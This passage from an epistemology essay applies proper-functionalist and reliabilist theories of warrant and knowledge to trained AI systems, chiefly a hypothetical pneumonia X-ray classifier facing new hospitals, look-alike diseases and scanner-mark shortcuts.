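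Boyce and Plantinga suggest instead that an environment is favorable if it contains no undetected fact that rules out what our faculties take for granted when we form a belief. For example, our faculties take for granted that the clock is running or that nobody nearby looks just like Paul. Boyce and Plantinga admit that they can't define "taking for granted", and they expect someone to find another counterexample. The idea is still useful for trained systems. A network that diagnoses pneumonia from a shadow takes for granted, in this sense, that few patients have a different disease with a similar shadow.

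### Millikan and Burge

Ruth Millikan based proper function on history. According to Graham (2023), in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, she proposed in 1984 that a belief is knowledge only if it is true because a process whose function is to form true beliefs functioned normally in normal conditions. Graham thinks she probably regarded this condition as nearly sufficient too. On her account, as on Plantinga's, a belief that is true in abnormal conditions isn't knowledge.

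Burge argues in *Entitlement* that every belief has the function of being true, because a false belief always fails in some way. The failure needn't be practical, since a false belief can help an animal survive, and Burge does not derive the function of belief from biology. *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement* (Graham and Pedersen 2020) summarizes his view of warrant as the normal exercise of a competence that is reliable in normal conditions. For perception, these are the conditions that gave perceptual states their content. Reliability that results from a bolt of lightning doesn't count.

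For Burge, a warranted true belief is knowledge only if it involves no Gettier-style luck, the person's beliefs are internally coherent, and the belief needs no further warrant. Burge's example of a belief that does need more involves a random draw in which you know that nine-tenths of the balls are red. You have warrant for believing that the first will be red, but even if it is, you may not have known that it would be. A system that reported that a patient had pneumonia just because most patients in the ward did would be in a similar position.

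### Graham's account

Graham's account begins with what functions are. A heart pumps blood and makes a regular noise, but only the pumping is its function. The difference is *etiological*, meaning that it depends on the history of causes that explains why the heart exists. Graham, in *Warrant, functions, history*, gives this definition, where X is a part of a system S. Z is a function of X in S if and only if:

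1. X does Z in S.
2. Z benefits S.
3. X exists in S because Z benefits S.

The benefit condition excludes certain clay crystals that form dams in streams. The dams keep the clay in place, which helps more crystals form, but nothing benefits, so damming streams isn't the crystals' function. A badly deformed heart that has never pumped blood still has the function of pumping, because earlier hearts of the same type did pump, and their pumping helps explain why the deformed heart exists.

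The third condition requires feedback, meaning that a thing's good effects help keep it or its kind in existence. Natural selection provides this feedback over generations. Graham argues that trial-and-error learning also provides it, within one lifetime, as when a child learning to tie his shoes keeps the movements that work.

The same history defines normal functioning as the way the thing worked when the feedback took place, and normal conditions as the circumstances where that happened, together with relevantly similar ones. If a surgeon removed a heart and kept it beating in a dish, it would be functioning normally but pumping no blood, because it would not be in normal conditions.

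Graham thinks a belief-forming process needs more than the function of forming true beliefs, because some things rarely fulfill their function. A sperm cell's function is to fertilize an egg, though perhaps one in a billion does. The process must have the function of forming true beliefs *reliably*, which means it must have persisted partly because it was reliable. By definition, such a process is reliable when it functions normally in normal conditions, but we still need evidence that a given process has this function.

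Some processes may be unreliable even in their normal conditions. *Why Should Warrant Persist in Demon Worlds?* (Graham 2019) mentions Burge's example of a rabbit whose perception of danger is unreliable even where rabbits normally live. Evolution may well favor false alarms over missed predators. Medical screening can involve a similar trade-off. When Zech and colleagues' network had its threshold set to miss few cases of pneumonia, nearly all its positive results were wrong at the NIH, where its training images came from. Those results wouldn't have warrant even in the network's normal conditions.

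Young birds illustrate this account. Suppose that the young of some species recognize a parent by its beak, which works well in the nest because nothing else there looks like a parent's beak. In a laboratory, a researcher shows them a cardboard beak, and they beg it for food. The birds are functioning normally, but in abnormal conditions. The nest would still be the normal conditions even if most birds of the species now lived in laboratories, because the nest is where their way of recognizing parents proved useful.

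If the birds have beliefs, their belief that a parent is in front of them is false. Suppose, though, that a parent happens to be standing behind the cardboard, so the belief is true. Plantinga would deny it warrant, since this isn't the environment the birds were designed for. Millikan would deny that it is knowledge for much the same reason. Burge and Graham would grant it warrant, but Burge thinks Gettier-style luck prevents knowledge, and the parent's presence looks like luck.

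### The deceiving demon

Burge and Graham allow warrant in abnormal conditions partly because of a problem that Stewart Cohen raised for reliabilism in the early 1980s. In Graham's version, from *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, Norma walks through a park and sees what is there. Vicki has exactly the same experiences, but she is floating in a vat and a computer feeds her false sensations (in the older version, a demon deceives the victim). Many philosophers think the victim knows nothing but is "no less justified" in her beliefs than we are in ours, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* puts it. If justification required reliability in one's present surroundings, Vicki would have almost no justified beliefs about what is around her.

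Some reliabilists accept that conclusion but add that Vicki is still rational. Others, including Alvin Goldman at one time, have said that her beliefs are justified because her way of forming them is reliable in the actual world. Graham objects with an example that Goldman published and credited to Cohen, in which the people of another world accurately sense their surroundings through clairvoyance waves. Their beliefs seem justified, though clairvoyance isn't reliable in the actual world. Graham's theory avoids this difficulty because the relevant conditions are those in which a process acquired its function, and for these people they would include the waves.

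It is still unclear why reliability in one place should make a belief any better in another. In Graham's reconstruction, Burge argues that warrant is compatible with error, including error caused by odd conditions such as distorting mirrors. He sees no principled line between a few such errors and a great many, so he concludes that warrant must also be compatible with massive deception.

Graham accepts the conclusion but not the argument. He imagines a critic who thinks warrant exists only in normal conditions. The critic can point out that errors happen in normal conditions too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look different in length because of the arrows at their ends. So the critic can accept that warranted beliefs are sometimes false while denying that warrant survives in abnormal conditions. The critic can also insist that being wrong occasionally is different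 from being wrong almost always, even if nobody can say exactly where the line is.

Graham's own explanation divides the route to truth into two parts, normal functioning and normal conditions. A car on a mechanic's lift can be in perfect working order even though it can't go anywhere. Vicki's perception may likewise be in perfect working order, provided she has an ordinary human history. Graham therefore distinguishes two grades of warrant. The lower grade requires only that a process that is reliable in normal conditions functions normally, while the higher grade also requires normal conditions. Vicki's beliefs have the lower grade.

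Graham's critic could agree that Vicki's perception works normally and still refuse to call this "warrant". Their remaining disagreement would be partly about the word. But it is still useful to distinguish how a system functions from the conditions it functions in, because someone who learns that the system gave a false answer will want to know which was at fault.

### What knowledge adds

In his 2023 chapter, Graham extends the two grades to five. Each includes the requirements of the ones above it in the table.

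| Grade of warrant | What it adds | Similar account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A process with the function of forming true beliefs, and reliable in normal conditions, functions normally | Michael Bergmann's account of justification, which drops Plantinga's environment condition |
| 2 | The process is in normal conditions | Plantinga's four conditions |
| 3 | The belief is true through normal functioning in normal conditions | Millikan's account of knowledge |
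| 4 | The process would not easily have produced a false belief in the circumstances | Plantinga's amended account |
| 5 | Beliefs formed by the process are true in all possible worlds | The view that knowledge requires infallibility |

Graham leaves open which grade knowledge requires, so he doesn't give a complete definition of knowledge. In *Warrant, functions, history*, he says that warrant, as he uses the word, is not enough to turn a true belief into knowledge. He also says that when a process fulfills its function outside normal conditions, it normally does so by accident. If so, a true belief formed in abnormal conditions is normally true by accident, however warranted it is, and the theory of knowledge is supposed to exclude such accidents.

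On this reading, Graham and Plantinga disagree less than their claims about warrant suggest. Both could say that the bird in the laboratory is not at fault and that it doesn't know its parent is there. Graham uses "warrant" for what the bird still has, while Plantinga uses it for what the bird lacks. Even if warrant in Graham's sense survives in unfamiliar conditions, it doesn't follow that knowledge does too.

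### Swampman and the relevance of history

The standard objection to proper functionalism uses a story by Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By chance, the tree's molecules rearrange themselves into a perfect duplicate of him. This Swampman walks away and talks just as Davidson would have. Ernest Sosa argued in 1993 that Swampman could have warranted beliefs soon after his creation, if not at once. But nobody designed him and he has no ancestors, so nothing in him seems to have a function.

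David Copp makes the objection more general. Graham quotes him as saying that whether a way of forming beliefs is appropriate does not depend on the details of human evolution, and would be no different if people had simply popped into existence.

The same objection applies to machines. Suppose a fault fills a computer's memory with random numbers that happen to match the weights of the trained X-ray system. The accidental network would give the same report as the trained one for every image, so it is hard to see why a report from one could be knowledge when the same report from the other could not.

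Boyce and Plantinga doubt that Swampman is possible, and suggest that if he is, he may have acquired a design plan by accident. If he has none, they argue, there is no way he is supposed to form beliefs, so his true beliefs are accidental, much like those in Gettier's examples. This comparison seems strained, because Gettier's Smith was right once, by a coincidence we wouldn't expect to happen again, whereas Swampman would go on being right about what he sees for the rest of his life. His origin was an accident, but his later successes have an ordinary explanation in how his eyes and brain work.

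Kenneth Boyce and Andrew Moon try to explain away the intuition that Swampman has knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they trace it to the principle that if one person's belief has warrant, so does the belief of anyone who forms it in the same way in a relevantly similar environment. They argue that this principle has counterexamples. Their argument, if correct, weakens the intuition but doesn't show that Swampman lacks knowledge.

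In reply, Graham distinguishes the moment of Swampman's creation from what comes later. At first Swampman is much worse off than Davidson was. His apparent memories of his own past are false, and he hasn't done any of the reasoning that supported Davidson's beliefs. If he seems to see a red ball, light from the ball hasn't had time to cause his experience. Graham adds that most philosophers of mind deny that Swampman has any beliefs with definite content at that moment.

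Parts of Swampman can later acquire functions through trial-and-error learning, without a designer or ancestors. Justin Garson has also argued that a thing can acquire a function by surviving in competition with others, even if it doesn't reproduce. For example, some neurons persist because of what they do, while the brain prunes others.

Graham now prefers the *organizational theory* of functions, which doesn't require competition either. On this theory, a part T of a self-organizing system S with different parts has the function F if T did F in the past, this helped S maintain itself, and T still exists partly for that reason. Swampman's heart pumps blood, which keeps him alive, and his living body repairs his heart. After enough cycles to rule out coincidence, pumping blood becomes the heart's function. In the same way, his perception can acquire the function of reliably forming true beliefs,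 if being right about his surroundings helps keep him alive.

There may still be a short period when Swampman perceives things correctly but nothing in him has a function yet. Graham thinks our intuitions about that period are, or should be, "wobbly". That seems a reasonable answer for Swampman, but it is less helpful for the accidental network, which doesn't maintain itself. Graham allows that an android or a whole society might be a self-organizing system, but a program that scores X-rays clearly isn't one. The accidental network might acquire a function if a hospital kept it because its reports were true. On its first day, it would have no function but would perform exactly as well as the trained network.

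A better defense of history is that we can use it to decide which cases to assess a network on, rather than to predict its performance. Suppose that both networks give a wrong report on a blurred image. The trained network's history may settle whether it malfunctioned or whether blurred images are outside its normal conditions. Neither description applies to the accidental network. Copp seems right that history makes no difference to what a thing can do now, but its present state doesn't settle which cases we should assess it on. A hospital could choose the cases to suit its own needs, but it would then be applying its own standard, not one that belongs to the network.

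### The three X-ray cases

To apply these views to the X-ray system, suppose that it has states that could be warranted, that its function is to report pneumonia correctly and reliably, and that the first hospital supplies its normal conditions. (What really fixes the normal conditions of a trained system is a difficult question in itself.)

In the lung case, only the scanner has changed. The system still responds to the shadow of the infection, as it did at the first hospital. Plantinga requires only a sufficiently similar environment, and Graham only relevantly similar circumstances. The system succeeded at the first hospital because infections cast visible shadows in the images. If the shadows are just as visible in the new scanner's images, the conditions are similar in the relevant way. The system's report then meets Plantinga's four conditions and has at least the third of Graham's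 grades, so there is a good case for calling it knowledge. If the new scanner blurred the shadows, Plantinga would withhold warrant even from a correct report, while Graham would still grant it the lowest grade.

In the look-alike case, the system also functions normally, but the conditions are abnormal, because a different disease that looks like pneumonia was rare among patients at the first hospital. Plantinga could say that the environment is unsuitable. If he regarded all hospitals as one large-scale environment, he could appeal instead to his resolution condition, since the system can't distinguish the two diseases any more than you can distinguish Paul from Peter. Either way, the report isn't knowledge. Graham would give it the lowest grade of warrant, even if most of the system's pneumonia reports at this hospital are false. That grade may be a fair assessment of the system, but it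 gives a doctor there no reason to trust the next report.

The scanner-mark case causes the most trouble. On Graham's definitions, a system that responds to a mark in the corner of the image seems to be working properly, though we might expect proper functionalists to deny this. Training kept the weights that detect the mark because they led to correct reports, so responding to the mark is how the system worked when it received feedback. It was also reliable at the first hospital. Conditions at the new hospital are similar, since the staff there have a similar habit. The report would then have the third grade of warrant, which is close to what Millikan required for knowledge.

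Graham could object that the system has no etiological function because it gets no benefit from its correct reports, but then the lung case would fail too. He could also object that the mark has no proper connection with pneumonia. The young birds make this objection harder to defend, because they also rely on a simple cue that works in one place and that cardboard can imitate. Unlike the beak, which is part of the parent, the mark is not part of the disease, but the definition of normal functioning does not require a cue to be part of what it indicates.

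Plantinga can more easily deny that the system knows, because a design plan can come from the designers' intentions. The engineers wanted a system that recognizes pneumonia in the lung, and they would regard one that reads scanner marks as defective. But they never specified how the network should recognize pneumonia. They left that to training, which rewarded the network for using the mark.

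## What the normal conditions of a trained system are

The verdicts on the three X-ray cases depend on the assumption that the first hospital's conditions are normal for the system. On Graham's theory, normal conditions are those in which a process acquired its function. For a young bird, those are the conditions in the nest, but for a trained network they are less clear. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, considers three answers: the training data, the designers' intentions and our ordinary ideas of what is normal. He finds all three unsatisfactory and proposes choosing the range of evaluation by similarity instead.

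Buijsman starts with a user who can't see an image and believes what a system reports about it. If we counted every possible input, this way of forming beliefs would be unreliable with almost any system, because many possible images are meaningless static and most classifiers can't answer "I don't know". Systems can also fail on sensible inputs when the world changes. Programs that predicted demand for goods failed early in the Covid pandemic, when people suddenly bought far more masks and hand gel. But Buijsman thinks users clearly can get justified beliefs from good systems, so he concludes that we should measure reliability over a smaller set of cases.

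That argument is about the user's justification, and only part of it applies to a system's knowledge. If the user believes every report, the question of which cases to count is the same for both. But the argument assumes that users have justified beliefs, which few people would deny. Whether the system knows anything is disputed, so we can't assume that it does and then choose a range of cases that supports that assumption.

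### The training data

The training data fit Graham's definition of normal conditions best, since the network got its feedback on them. Engineers also usually have a record of the training data, whereas nobody has a record of the nests in which a bird's ancestors grew up. Graham's normal conditions include relevantly similar ones, so Buijsman also counts anything sufficiently similar to the training data as normal.

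He objects that the data may leave out normal cases. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues tested Inception-v3, a Google network trained on 1.2 million photographs, on 3D computer models of 30 objects, including 20 vehicles. On ordinary views, the network was right 83% of the time. The researchers then turned each object at random and varied its position and distance from the camera. For the median object, the network was right only 3.09% of the time. This is the source of the often-quoted figure that such networks misclassify 97% of poses. Turning an object by eight to ten degrees could change a correct answer into a wrong one.

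The 97% figure also depends on a range of evaluation. Random turns make a bus as likely to be upside down as upright, which isn't true of buses on roads, so the result doesn't imply that a self-driving car with this network would misidentify 97% of the buses it met. But accidents do overturn buses, and a car should be able to recognize an overturned bus. Buijsman also mentions a network that read a stop sign as a speed limit because of a few pieces of tape on it. He blames the training data in such cases for failing to capture the normal environment.

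Later systems recognize objects in odd poses better, though unevenly. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) asked people and machines to choose between two names for an object, so guessing would score 50%. Five vision networks averaged 99.6% on upright objects but 67.1% on rotated ones. People with unlimited time scored 98.9% on the rotated ones. Among models trained on both images and text, scores on rotated objects ranged from 45.8% for Claude 3 Opus to 97.7% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, both from 2024. The test was somewhat unfair to the machines because the researchers chose nearly half of the rotated images after another network had failed on them.

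A pose can also be familiar for one question and unfamiliar for another. According to *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open-source models were right 84.2% of the time about whether an object had turned. On two tests of how far it had turned, they averaged 37.1% and 39.2%, when guessing would give 33.3%.

Graham could still hold that the training data determine a network's normal conditions, and accept that an overturned bus is outside Inception-v3's. On this view the network hasn't malfunctioned, though the engineers may have trained it badly. That seems right as an account of where the network's reliability came from. It doesn't settle which cases the network ought to handle, and Buijsman's objection is convincing against anyone who thinks the training data settle that too. But whether a correct answer is knowledge seems to depend more on where the reliability came from. If a network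 that has seen only upright buses happens to identify an overturned one, its answer is just as lucky even if it was supposed to handle overturned buses.

### The designers' intentions

The engineers who build a self-driving car intend it to recognize stop signs even when the signs have tape on them. If their intentions determine the normal conditions, a network that misreads taped signs is unreliable under normal conditions, which is the conclusion Buijsman wants.

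But intentions can be too ambitious. Engineers might intend the X-ray system to work in every hospital in the world, though they trained it in only one. If its overall performance across all those hospitals were poor, even its reports at the first hospital would count as unreliable. Intentions can also be too modest. Buijsman suggests that the designers of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, probably just wanted a larger version of their previous model. It could also handle many tasks they hadn't expected. It would be odd if users couldn't form justified beliefs from its answers on those tasks merely because its success surprised its designers.

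Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, offer a way to correct the designers' intentions. Their theory is about trustworthiness rather than knowledge, but it also relies on functions. An artifact has a *design function* because of what its makers intended. It may also have an *etiological function*, which is what it does that helps explain why things of its kind continue to exist. Knives have both, since their makers intend them to cut and people keep making them because they do. If the two functions conflict, the etiological one takes priority. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detecting system whose design prevents it from recognizing simple tumors. It works as designed, but they consider it malfunctioning, because systems of its kind continue to exist partly because they recognize tumors.

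This helps with GPT-3, which could acquire functions its designers never intended if people kept using it for unplanned tasks because it did them well. But like the accidental network, it would have been just as reliable before it acquired them.

The theory might also help with the scanner-mark case, where the network appeared to be functioning normally, given its own history. If systems of its kind exist because they detect signs of disease in the body, we can say that it is malfunctioning. But the network belongs to several kinds, and different things may explain the success of each. It is a diagnostic system, a neural network for chest images, and a network trained at a hospital with a certain habit.

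An etiological function may also have nothing to do with truth. In *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, Carter (2023) doubts that Simion and Kelp's account works for systems whose function isn't to represent anything. In one of his examples, YouTube's recommender is perfect at keeping people watching while it spreads conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that it would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching. That is a reasonable answer about trust, but a theory of knowledge also needs the system to have the function of getting things right.

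Kelp and Simion add that a thing ought to fulfill its function only when it functions normally in normal conditions. A GPS device that nobody installs in a car doesn't guide anyone, but that isn't a fault in the device. So even if we know what a system is for, we still have to identify its normal conditions.

### Ordinary ideas of what is normal

We could instead rely on our everyday judgment of what is normal. Most people have normal faces, whatever a dataset contains or the designers had in mind. A face-reading system that fails on many of them is then unreliable in normal conditions, which sounds right.

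Buijsman argues that this approach can hide real differences in reliability. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that classified people as male or female from photographs of their faces. The error rate was never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but was as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Buijsman therefore contrasts an accuracy of about 99% with one of 65.3%, when guessing would give about 50%. Buolamwini and Gebru also found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection of faces and 86.2% of another.

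If the faces were split evenly between these two groups, such a system would be right about 82% of the time, but that isn't its accuracy on either group. Buijsman thinks a user can be justified in believing its report about a white man, because training on many similar faces explains its high accuracy there. Similarly, if a reliable ability produced that report, failures on very different faces needn't stop it from counting as the system's own knowledge. Whether to use the system on the public is a separate question, and those failures are a strong reason not to.

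The companies named in *Gender Shades* later updated their systems and substantially reduced the gaps, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). Other classifiers still have large gaps. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) describes tests of three classifiers on faces made by image generators. All three did well on men's faces, but one, InsightFace, correctly classified only 12.3% of the "unhappy" women produced by a newer generator, while another, FairFace, was much more stable. Results on generated faces may not apply to photographs. Still, normal faces differ in many ways besides skin tone, and a system may be reliable across one of these differences and not another.

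### Systems with several histories

Buijsman mostly discusses systems that engineers train on labeled examples for a single task. Language models usually have a more complicated history. Once a model can predict text, engineers train it on examples of good answers and reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. After release, users give it instructions and the company keeps changing it.

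Different stages of training reward different things. Text prediction can reward a popular falsehood as much as a truth, because people write both. Rewarding the answers people prefer may give a model the function of pleasing them, which only partly overlaps with being right. Since Graham requires a process to have the function of reliably forming true beliefs, the relevant normal conditions would be those in which feedback favored true answers. If engineers reward a model for solving math problems correctly, these conditions include similar math problems, but not necessarily medical questions.

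A later stage of training also keeps much of what earlier stages produced. Suppose that engineers had trained the X-ray network on everyday photographs before they trained it on chest images. The part that detects edges might have proved useful on the photographs, and the part that detects the shadow of pneumonia only on the chest images. Each part would then have its own normal conditions. The network as a whole would have no single set, though the conditions for each part would still be determinate. We should therefore ask about the normal conditions of the ability that produced a particular answer. For a large language model, researchers often can't trace an answer to one ability, and there may not always be a fact about which stage an ability comes from.

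Training on much of the web widens a model's normal conditions, because the model gets feedback on many more kinds of cases, but it doesn't make every combination of them familiar. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested five families of vision models, some of them trained on billions of images with captions. The models scored between 5.4 and 11 percentage points lower on pictures of objects that rarely appear together, such as a toaster and a car, than on pictures of objects that usually do, such as a toaster and a microwave. Larger models had smaller gaps, but more training data did not narrow them. So a toaster next to a car can be somewhat unfamiliar even to a model trained on vast numbers of pictures of toasters and cars. The drop is modest, though, and a model may still be reliable on the unusual pictures.

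An instruction can change which answer is correct. A doctor could tell a general-purpose model to report pneumonia whenever it is a possibility, as in the labels at Mount Sinai, or only when it is likely. But if the model never got useful feedback on chest images, telling it to act as an expert radiologist doesn't bring them within its normal conditions, because an instruction can't change the model's history. The instruction may still affect which of its abilities the model uses, so the same image could be within the relevant normal conditions after one instruction and outside them after another.

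When an update changes a system's accuracy, its reliability depends on which outputs are counted. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, points out that reliabilists rarely specify which period's outputs determine whether a process is reliable at a given moment. He describes several options, including Historical Reliability, which counts all outputs so far, and Proximate Reliability, which counts only outputs near that moment. Suppose the X-ray system has made 10,000 reports, 90% of them true, and then a bad update leaves only 40% of the next 1,000 true. Its historical reliability is still about 85%, but its proximate reliability is 40%.

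A doctor deciding whether to believe the next report should use the lower figure. To explain why, it seems better to ask whether the update changed the ability that produces the reports than to say that it created a new process with no earlier record. If every update created a new process, even one that changed only how the report looks on the screen would erase a good record. Frise instead argues that every plausible choice of period has unacceptable consequences, and that this is a reason not to make justification depend on reliability at all.

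Conditions can also change while the system stays the same, sometimes because people use it. Grote and colleagues call this effect performativity and give the example of epidemic models that influence lockdown decisions. In the X-ray example, doctors who trust the system might start sending it only the images they find difficult. The system would then no longer be working under the conditions in which it learned to be reliable, even at the hospital where it was trained.

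### The generality problem

Describing the process more precisely might seem to remove the need to choose a range of conditions. "Believing the X-ray system" leads to the truth more often at one hospital than at another. "Believing the X-ray system at the training hospital" happens at only one hospital, so its reliability can't vary between hospitals.

This suggestion runs into the *generality problem*. Any single act of forming a belief belongs to indefinitely many types. When a doctor believes a medical program, the same act could be classed as believing a machine, a medical program, this program, or this program on a Tuesday. Each type has its own reliability, so a reliabilist needs a principled way to choose one.

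Buijsman argues that most of the existing proposals he considers give broad types. Juan Comesaña classifies processes by the evidence for the belief, and for a user who knows nothing else, that evidence is always that the system reported it. Erik Olsson and Martin Jönsson use the types that people naturally choose, and in Jönsson's experiments people chose broad ones, such as seeing and hearing. For Jack Lyons, two beliefs come from the same process if the believer goes through the same mental steps, with the same values for anything that systematically affects those steps. A user who accepts every report meets this condition at every hospital. On all these views, the process is the same at both hospitals, and we still have to choose which cases to count.

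James Beebe's proposal gives much narrower types. He divides a process by every factor that affects the probability of a true result, until no further division makes a difference. For example, someone who multiplies whole numbers by adding them is right for 1 of the 100 ordered pairs of numbers from 1 to 10, because the sum equals the product only for 2 and 2. The method is right for 1 of the 9 pairs from 1 to 3, for 1 of the 4 pairs from 1 to 2, and always for the pair 2 and 2. Dividing in this way eventually produces one type that contains only true beliefs and another that contains only false ones. Every true belief, including a lucky guess, would then come from a perfectly reliable process.

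Lyons, who invented the multiplication example, used it against both narrow types and narrow ranges, since a range containing only 2 and 2 would have the same result. Buijsman replies that a range must have some minimum size, and that we must choose the range without first checking where the process succeeds.

His argument for broad types is weaker when we apply it to the system instead of the user. He says a system follows the same steps for every input, but that is true only of its basic calculations. A network might use the scanner's mark when there is one and examine the lung when there isn't. A user would treat all its reports alike, but researchers could find two processes inside it without knowing which reports were true. This finer division wouldn't be arbitrary, and it could separate some shortcuts from genuine abilities. But it wouldn't help in the look-alike case, because the network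 processes both diseases in the same way. Its reports would still be more reliable at the training hospital than at the new one, so we would still need a range.

### Athena and Fortuna

Some philosophers would instead widen the range of conditions. David Henderson and Terence Horgan argued in 2006 that a good process should be reliable across a wide range of possible worlds, which they call *transglobal* reliability.

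In Henderson and Horgan's example, Athena and Fortuna are in a region full of barn facades, which look like barns from the road but have nothing behind them. Athena has long experience of recognizing barns. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, and because it was yellow, she now believes that every yellow building is a barn. By chance, all the yellow buildings in the region are real barns and all the real barns are yellow. Fortuna's method therefore works perfectly there, while Athena's often fails. Yet only Athena seems justified in her beliefs. Henderson and Horgan argue that this is because her method, unlike Fortuna's, would be reliable in many other worlds.

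The network in the look-alike case resembles Athena, since it has learned to recognize the right thing but is now surrounded by imitations. The network in the scanner-mark case resembles Fortuna, since it relies on a superficial feature that happens to work at the new hospital. Measuring reliability over many possible hospitals would rightly rank a network that reads lungs above one that reads scanner marks.

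Many good processes would fail a test this wide. Graham points out that birds that recognize others by their beaks would fail it, and the odd-pose results suggest that many image classifiers would too. Graham thinks Fortuna's beliefs are unjustified simply because her method is reliable only by accident, and Buijsman agrees. Neither needs to consider remote possible worlds to reach this verdict.

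All of this concerns justification. Even if Athena is justified, many philosophers would deny that she *knows* she is looking at a barn when she happens to look at a real one.

### Similar contents and similar inputs

Buijsman's own proposal limits the range of evaluation in two ways. First, the cases must have similar content, so that the system gives a similar answer or should have given one, because a system can be good at some answers and bad at others. Image classifiers, for example, are better at recognizing teapots and hammers than screens and printers. Second, the inputs must be similar to the actual one. If the system's report is about a Black woman's face, we should look mainly at faces similar to hers, and likewise for a white man's face. The variations also have to be plausible, so we needn't consider faces with three eyes.

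As one way to measure similarity, he gives a formula that Wachter and colleagues published in 2017. For two inputs x and x′, each made up of several features k:

dist(x, x′) = the sum over all features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance between the values of that feature in the data and their median. Dividing by it prevents a feature with large numbers, such as income, from outweighing one with small numbers, such as age.

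Suppose the X-ray system receives only two numbers for each image, shadow width and brightness. Their median absolute deviations are 4 mm and 10 units. In the actual image, the shadow is 20 mm wide and the brightness is 50. An image with a 22 mm shadow and a brightness of 60 is at a distance of 2/4 + 10/10 = 1.5. An image with a 32 mm shadow and a brightness of 50 is at a distance of 12/4 + 0 = 3. Without dividing by the deviations, both would be at a distance of 12. If we set the limit at 2, only the image with the 22 mm shadow is in the range.

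Suppose 200 test images are within the limit. The system reports pneumonia in 100 of them, and 90 of those reports are correct. It reports no pneumonia in the other 100, but 20 of those patients have it. We exclude the 80 healthy patients it correctly cleared, because "pneumonia" was neither its answer nor the right answer. This leaves 120 cases, of which the system got 90 right, so its reliability is 75%. Counting all 200 images would give 85%, and counting only the reports of pneumonia would give 90%.

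Buijsman includes the missed cases because a process that often overlooks something isn't good at detecting it. But missed cases seem less relevant to whether a particular report of pneumonia is knowledge. A birdwatcher who names a bird only when she is sure may miss most of the birds around her, but when she does name one, she can still know what it is.

A similarity measure can expose some shortcuts. In the scanner-mark case, removing the mark changes only a few pixels, so the image without it would be very close to the original. If such images are plausible, the range includes them, and the network will often be wrong about them.

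The look-alike case is harder for the proposal. Images of the other disease resemble images of pneumonia wherever the patients are. If the system received exactly the same image at both hospitals, the same possible images would be similar to it each time. To explain why its report is more reliable at the training hospital, we also need to know how common the other disease is at each place. Buijsman allows the range to favor probable changes to an input, and the relevant probabilities could be those at the hospital in question. But then the range would depend on where people use the system, which he wanted to leave out.

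Buijsman also has to decide how large the range should be. A very small range makes Athena's method unreliable even in a small region of facades, while a very large one includes cardboard beaks and so makes the young bird's method unreliable even in the nest. He accepts that Athena would lose her justification if the region were large and varied enough to fill the range. She would keep it in a smaller region, though she might not notice the difference.

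Finally, a method could be reliable over all sufficiently similar cases by luck. Buijsman therefore adds that the reliability must be non-accidental. He suggests that this condition is met when a history of selection or training has adjusted the process to such cases, but leaves a full account to future work. The training data therefore still matter, but they now explain the system's reliability instead of setting the range of cases over which it must be reliable.

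In the scanner-mark case, training explains why the network responds to the mark, but not why the mark goes with pneumonia at the new hospital. On one possible account, a method's reliability is non-accidental if whatever made it reliable in training also makes it reliable now. The lung case passes this test, because infections cast shadows at both hospitals. The scanner-mark case fails it if the two hospitals developed their habits independently. But if both hospitals followed a national rule that sends the sickest patients to the type of scanner that leaves the mark, that rule would explain the network's reliability at both, and a network that never examines the lung would pass.

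## How much can be known when conditions are partly abnormal

A hospital can be unusual in one respect and ordinary in every other, so an AI system used there might know less than it would elsewhere but still know something. Theories that sort conditions into normal and abnormal cannot easily account for this. Goodman and Salow (2022), in *Epistemology Normalized*, instead compare situations as more or less normal. They write about what people know, but their theory relies only on a person's evidence and the situations compatible with it, so we can apply it to a machine that has something like evidence and beliefs.

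### Reading a scale

In Goodman and Salow's example, Bjorn steps on a cheap digital scale that reads 175.4 pounds. Even if he weighs exactly that much, he doesn't learn this from the reading, because the scale isn't accurate enough. He learns only that his weight is in some interval around 175.4. If the scale is badly wrong, the interval has to be wider, since it must include his real weight.

To explain this, Goodman and Salow consider every situation compatible with Bjorn's evidence, in this case every weight he could have while the scale reads 175.4. The larger the scale's error, the less normal the situation. Bjorn can rule out the situations that are *sufficiently* less normal than his actual one, and he knows whatever is true in all the others.

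Other principles limit what he can exclude. He can never exclude his actual situation, because nobody can know something false. He can exclude a situation only if his evidence allows another that is sufficiently more normal. If he can't exclude one situation, he also can't exclude any other that his evidence allows and that is at least as normal. Goodman and Salow call this last principle *convexity*. It explains why someone who reads a stopped clock at the right moment doesn't know the time. Suppose the clock stopped at twelve and it is now noon. Coming across that clock at 12:15 would be just as normal, so for all the person knows, it is 12:15.

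If the scale is moderately wrong, Bjorn seems to know less about his weight than if it were accurate, but more than if it were wildly wrong. This would not be possible if situations were simply normal or abnormal, because in any abnormal situation he would know only what his evidence entails, such as the scale's reading.

### Estimating bone age

In another invented example, a system estimates the age of a child's bones from a hand X-ray and reports 10.0 years. Suppose that situations become less normal as the error in the system's estimate grows, and that a situation is sufficiently less normal than the actual one if its error is more than 1 year larger.

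If the real bone age is 10.5, the error is 0.5. The system can exclude errors above 1.5, so it knows the age is between 8.5 and 11.5. If the real age is 13, the error is 3 and the system can exclude only errors above 4. It then knows only that the age is between 6 and 14, which still excludes the bones of a typical five-year-old.

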